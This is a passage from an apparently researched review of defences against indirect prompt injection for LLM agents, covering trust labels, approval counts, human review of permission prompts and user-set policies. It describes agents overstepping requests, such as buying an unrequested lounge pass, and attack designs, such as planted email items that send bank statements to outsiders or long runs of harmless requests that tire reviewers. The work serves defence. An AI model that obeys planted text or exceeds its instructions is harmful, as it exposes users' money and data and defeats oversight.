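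The loss also depends on how much of the agent's work a refusal interrupts. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), usually stops only the offending subprocess or network connection, so the agent can see the failure and try another way. Across four models, the task completion rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

### Counting approvals as well as finished tasks

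Kolluri and colleagues argue that most published comparisons are unfair in how they count tasks lost to security limits. In these tests, no one can approve the protected agent's actions, so any action its policy forbids fails. The unprotected agent can make every payment and send every message as if a person had approved each one. In many products a person has to approve these actions, and the tests don't count the time this takes.

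Their alternative uses two measures. Let *v(i)* be the number of times the user must step in during task *i*. For an agent without labels, that is every consequential action. For an agent with labels, it is only the actions that fail the policy check. The approval load adds up these interventions over the tasks the agent finishes, and completion within *k* approvals is the share of all tasks it finishes with at most *k* interventions:

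```
approval load        =  sum of v(i) over all finished tasks
completion within k  =  (finished tasks with v(i) ≤ k) / (all tasks)
```

Suppose two assistants attempt the same five tasks. The basic one asks before every consequential action, and the other uses labels.

| Task | Approvals, basic assistant | Approvals, assistant with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | 0 | 0 |
| Pay a saved supplier an amount the user has named | 1 | 0 |
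| Copy three emails to a named colleague | 1 | 0 |
| Carry out a three-item list from an email | 3 | 3 |
| Plan a trip | Not finished | Not finished |

With no approvals, the basic assistant finishes 20% of tasks and the one with labels finishes 60%. With up to three approvals per task, both finish 80%. The approval load is 5 for the basic assistant and 3 for the one with labels. A conventional comparison would suggest that labels reduce completion by 20 points, because it would compare the basic assistant with unlimited approvals (80%) to the one with labels and no approvals (60%).

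Neither measure is enough alone. Because the load counts only finished tasks, an agent can lower it by failing more often. The load also counts a glance at a familiar payee the same as a careful reading of a long email. Kolluri and colleagues ran their tests without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every legitimate request. Their labels make approval unnecessary only as a defence against planted text, so a model that misreads an amount or misunderstands the request can still do damage without triggering a check.

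### PRUDENTIA and the planner that knows the rules

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, used these measures to test PRUDENTIA, an agent they built on top of FIDES. FIDES does not give its planner the policy, so the planner often has no information about a rule until a call fails. PRUDENTIA puts each tool's rule in the tool's description, and its planner tracks the label on its own conversation. Before revealing hidden text, the planner must state why the text is needed and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. PRUDENTIA enforces the policy with the same code as FIDES, so poor planning can waste the user's time but cannot bypass a check.

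The table gives results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows the share of tasks finished without approval, then the approval load for the whole benchmark.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 28.0%, 59.4 | 24.3%, 48.2 | 32.8%, 48.6 | 35.1%, 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 38.4%, 39.4 | 35.5%, 32.4 | 42.5%, 34.6 | 43.4%, 40.4 |
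| FIDES | 50.3%, 7.8 | 50.1%, 18.8 | 53.2%, 36.8 | 57.1%, 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 42.5%, 23.8 | 59.1%, 16.4 | 59.4%, 19.2 | 72.7%, 7.3 |

Adding labels to the basic agent cut its approval load by a factor of up to 1.5 without changing how many tasks it could finish with unlimited approvals. In the paper's main results, which come from o3-mini and o4-mini, PRUDENTIA cut the load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES and finished up to 9 percentage points more tasks without any approval. The improvement was much larger with GPT-5. PRUDENTIA finished 72.7% of tasks without any approval, while the basic agent finished 72.3% with unlimited approvals. On this benchmark, a good enough planner made up for nearly all the losses the labels had seemed to cause.

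With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures. This fits Kolluri and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason step by step handle hidden variables better. A low load can also mislead. FIDES had a low load with GPT-4o but finished only 56% of tasks, even with unlimited approvals.

PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals by using more computing. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, depending on the setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for basic labelling. With o4-mini, banking tasks took about eight turns instead of fewer than three. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this overhead. A few cents is a small price for avoiding an interruption, but users waiting for an answer will notice the delay from the extra turns.

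### One endorsement or ten approvals

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user with a different kind of question. Suppose a colleague's email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action such as sending a message. The email is untrusted, but the planner has to read it to know what to do.

- If the planner reads the email without endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted. Each of the ten actions then fails the policy check, and the user has to approve all ten.
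- If the user first endorses the email, PRUDENTIA relabels it as trusted. The planner reads it and carries out all ten actions without asking again.

Endorsement therefore saves nine interruptions. For a list that leads to *n* actions it saves *n* − 1, so it makes no difference for a single action and adds an interruption if no consequential action follows. PRUDENTIA lets the planner choose whether to request endorsement. In one test the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner only had to show the user text, so it revealed the calendar entries and an email without endorsement and finished without any approval. Skipping endorsement carries a risk, since an attacker could plant a false link for the assistant to display.

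Endorsing a document is also a much broader decision than approving an action. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the colleague's list, far down in a quoted reply, asking for last month's bank statements to be sent to an outside address. If the user endorses the email after reading the first few lines, the planner can treat the eleventh item as the user's own request, and the trusted-action policy will allow it. With separate approvals, the user would see a request to send bank statements to a stranger, though only after approving ten harmless requests. Endorsing the email with the electricity bill would likewise make the attacker's account number trusted.

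Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks, but they assume that a person reviews and stops the actions an injection causes. They leave the design of the review prompts to future work and suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker cannot change. A designer could reduce the risk further by letting an endorsement cover only reversible actions and requiring separate approval for payments and messages to new recipients. PRUDENTIA already rules out one kind of blanket permission, declaring private data public in advance, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who will receive it.

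### How carefully people read the prompts

Endorsement and approval protect users only if they read what they agree to. Long before AI agents, studies of phones and desktop computers had raised doubts about whether users do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise three of these studies in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people notice or understand the permissions an app requests at installation. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people habitually accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a security warning's effect depends heavily on its design.

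Users of coding agents approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they object when a question seems worth considering.

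Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

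Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own files, so careful users might do better than 13.6%. The dangerous commands were also easier to recognise than a changed payee. An automatic check would probably miss a changed payee too, unless it had the right account to compare against. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

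The decline during a session means asking more often can make an assistant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can have a worse outcome than one that refers five, because the reviewer tires. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that causes a long run of harmless requests before the harmful one.

Tired users also switch the prompts off. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

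### What a better prompt can achieve

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with more information. In one of their scenarios, the user wants to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

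Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, six of them harmful. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
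| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The advantage of the consequence statement over the log is less certain, because the statistical range for that difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Real users would probably approve more, since attacks are rare in ordinary use and these volunteers had more reason to expect them.

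The better prompt, with the consequence statement, took about twice as long as the short one. Combining these times with the GPT-5 results above gives a rough estimate of the total. The basic agent's 52 approvals would take about 14 minutes with the short prompt and 29 minutes with the better one, while PRUDENTIA's 7.3 approvals would take about 4 minutes with the better one. The better prompt therefore suits an assistant that seldom asks, which could use it every time and still save most of the approval time. The two studies used different tasks, so the minutes are only illustrative.

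More information does not always help people judge how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident, partly because they had run general checks that could not have revealed it. Users could easily make the same mistake with an operating-system assistant that reports "bill paid" after paying the wrong account.

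The timing of interruptions also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate points in a long task with confirmation only at the end. Among 48 participants, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred them. A well-timed interruption can therefore save work by catching an error before later steps depend on it, even though it adds to the approval load.

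### Standing rules that mostly say "ask"

Users could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary. The other 7 went beyond the request, though no attacker was involved, and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

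One group approved every action themselves. For another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the group. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
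| Prompts during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action, but they blocked fewer unwanted actions and did not reliably save time. This was mostly because of the rules they chose. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that was asked about every action approved only 40% of the same actions. Yan's data do not show why the rule writers approved more, but they may have felt protected by their rules and read the later prompts less carefully.

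The comparison has weaknesses, since late recruits all joined the group with its own rules and the difference from automatic review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The result is still a warning for Windows and macOS, which both offer a setting to ask each time. Users who choose it may feel in control while relying on later, hurried decisions for most of their protection. Unlike "ask before spending money", a rule that names the electricity company's saved account would settle the question in advance.

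### Work for developers

Much of the extra work falls on developers before any user sees a prompt. For the seL4 prototype, Alhindi had to split the tools by function, and wrote them as small C programs and wrote the agents in MicroPython, a compact version of Python. With drivers and network software included, the system of five agents and five tools came to 22 separate programs.

Labeling takes a different kind of work. Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers that label each field of a tool's results, and they adjusted the planner's instructions by hand. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer of a real mail connector has no such list of attacks and must work out which fields a stranger could write to. Marking too many fields as untrusted would block legitimate tasks, and missing one could let an attack through.

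A model could do some of the labelling. Yan had one label 120 tools from their names, descriptions and input fields, then simulated a rule forbidding each category of action. With the model's labels, the simulation failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. The model also labelled several difficult tools inconsistently when asked repeatedly. Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The tests did not include misleading descriptions written by an attacker.

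Experts disagree about how hard it is to add limits to an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues consider the problem solved, at least in prototypes, because Progent and FORGE can check an agent's actions without changing its code. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, call retrofitting "difficult and error-prone". They tested four popular agents, including OpenClaw and a version wrapped in a secure runtime, and several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. Safe operation required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. The two views are compatible if adding the checks is easy but writing the right rules for them is hard. Anthropic points out that developers also have to reconfigure a sandbox each time the agent gains an ability.

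### A burden, or a condition for leaving the assistant alone

A user who watches the assistant work will mostly find the limits a burden. They would notice that SA-CUA finishes about half as many desktop tasks as an unprotected agent, and might believe they could have caught an attack themselves. Close supervision also defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. If limits and prompts become annoying enough, users switch them off and lose the protection.

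The same limits can increase how much an assistant gets done when it works overnight. Nobody is there to approve anything, so a basic agent that has to ask before consequential actions stops at the first one. With GPT-5, it would finish 35% of AgentDojo's tasks, while PRUDENTIA would finish 73%. An agent that never asked could finish as many, but a single planted email could then direct its payments and messages without anyone noticing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) studied 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automatic review they cannot inspect.

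How much a limit disrupts the user's work also depends on what happens after a refusal. Benchmarks count a blocked task as a failure, but an assistant on someone's own device can save its work and wait. It could pay the regular electricity bill overnight if the payee is already saved and the amount is within a limit the user has set. A first bill from a new supplier is probably not due for weeks, so it could wait a few hours until the user can confirm the account number in the morning.
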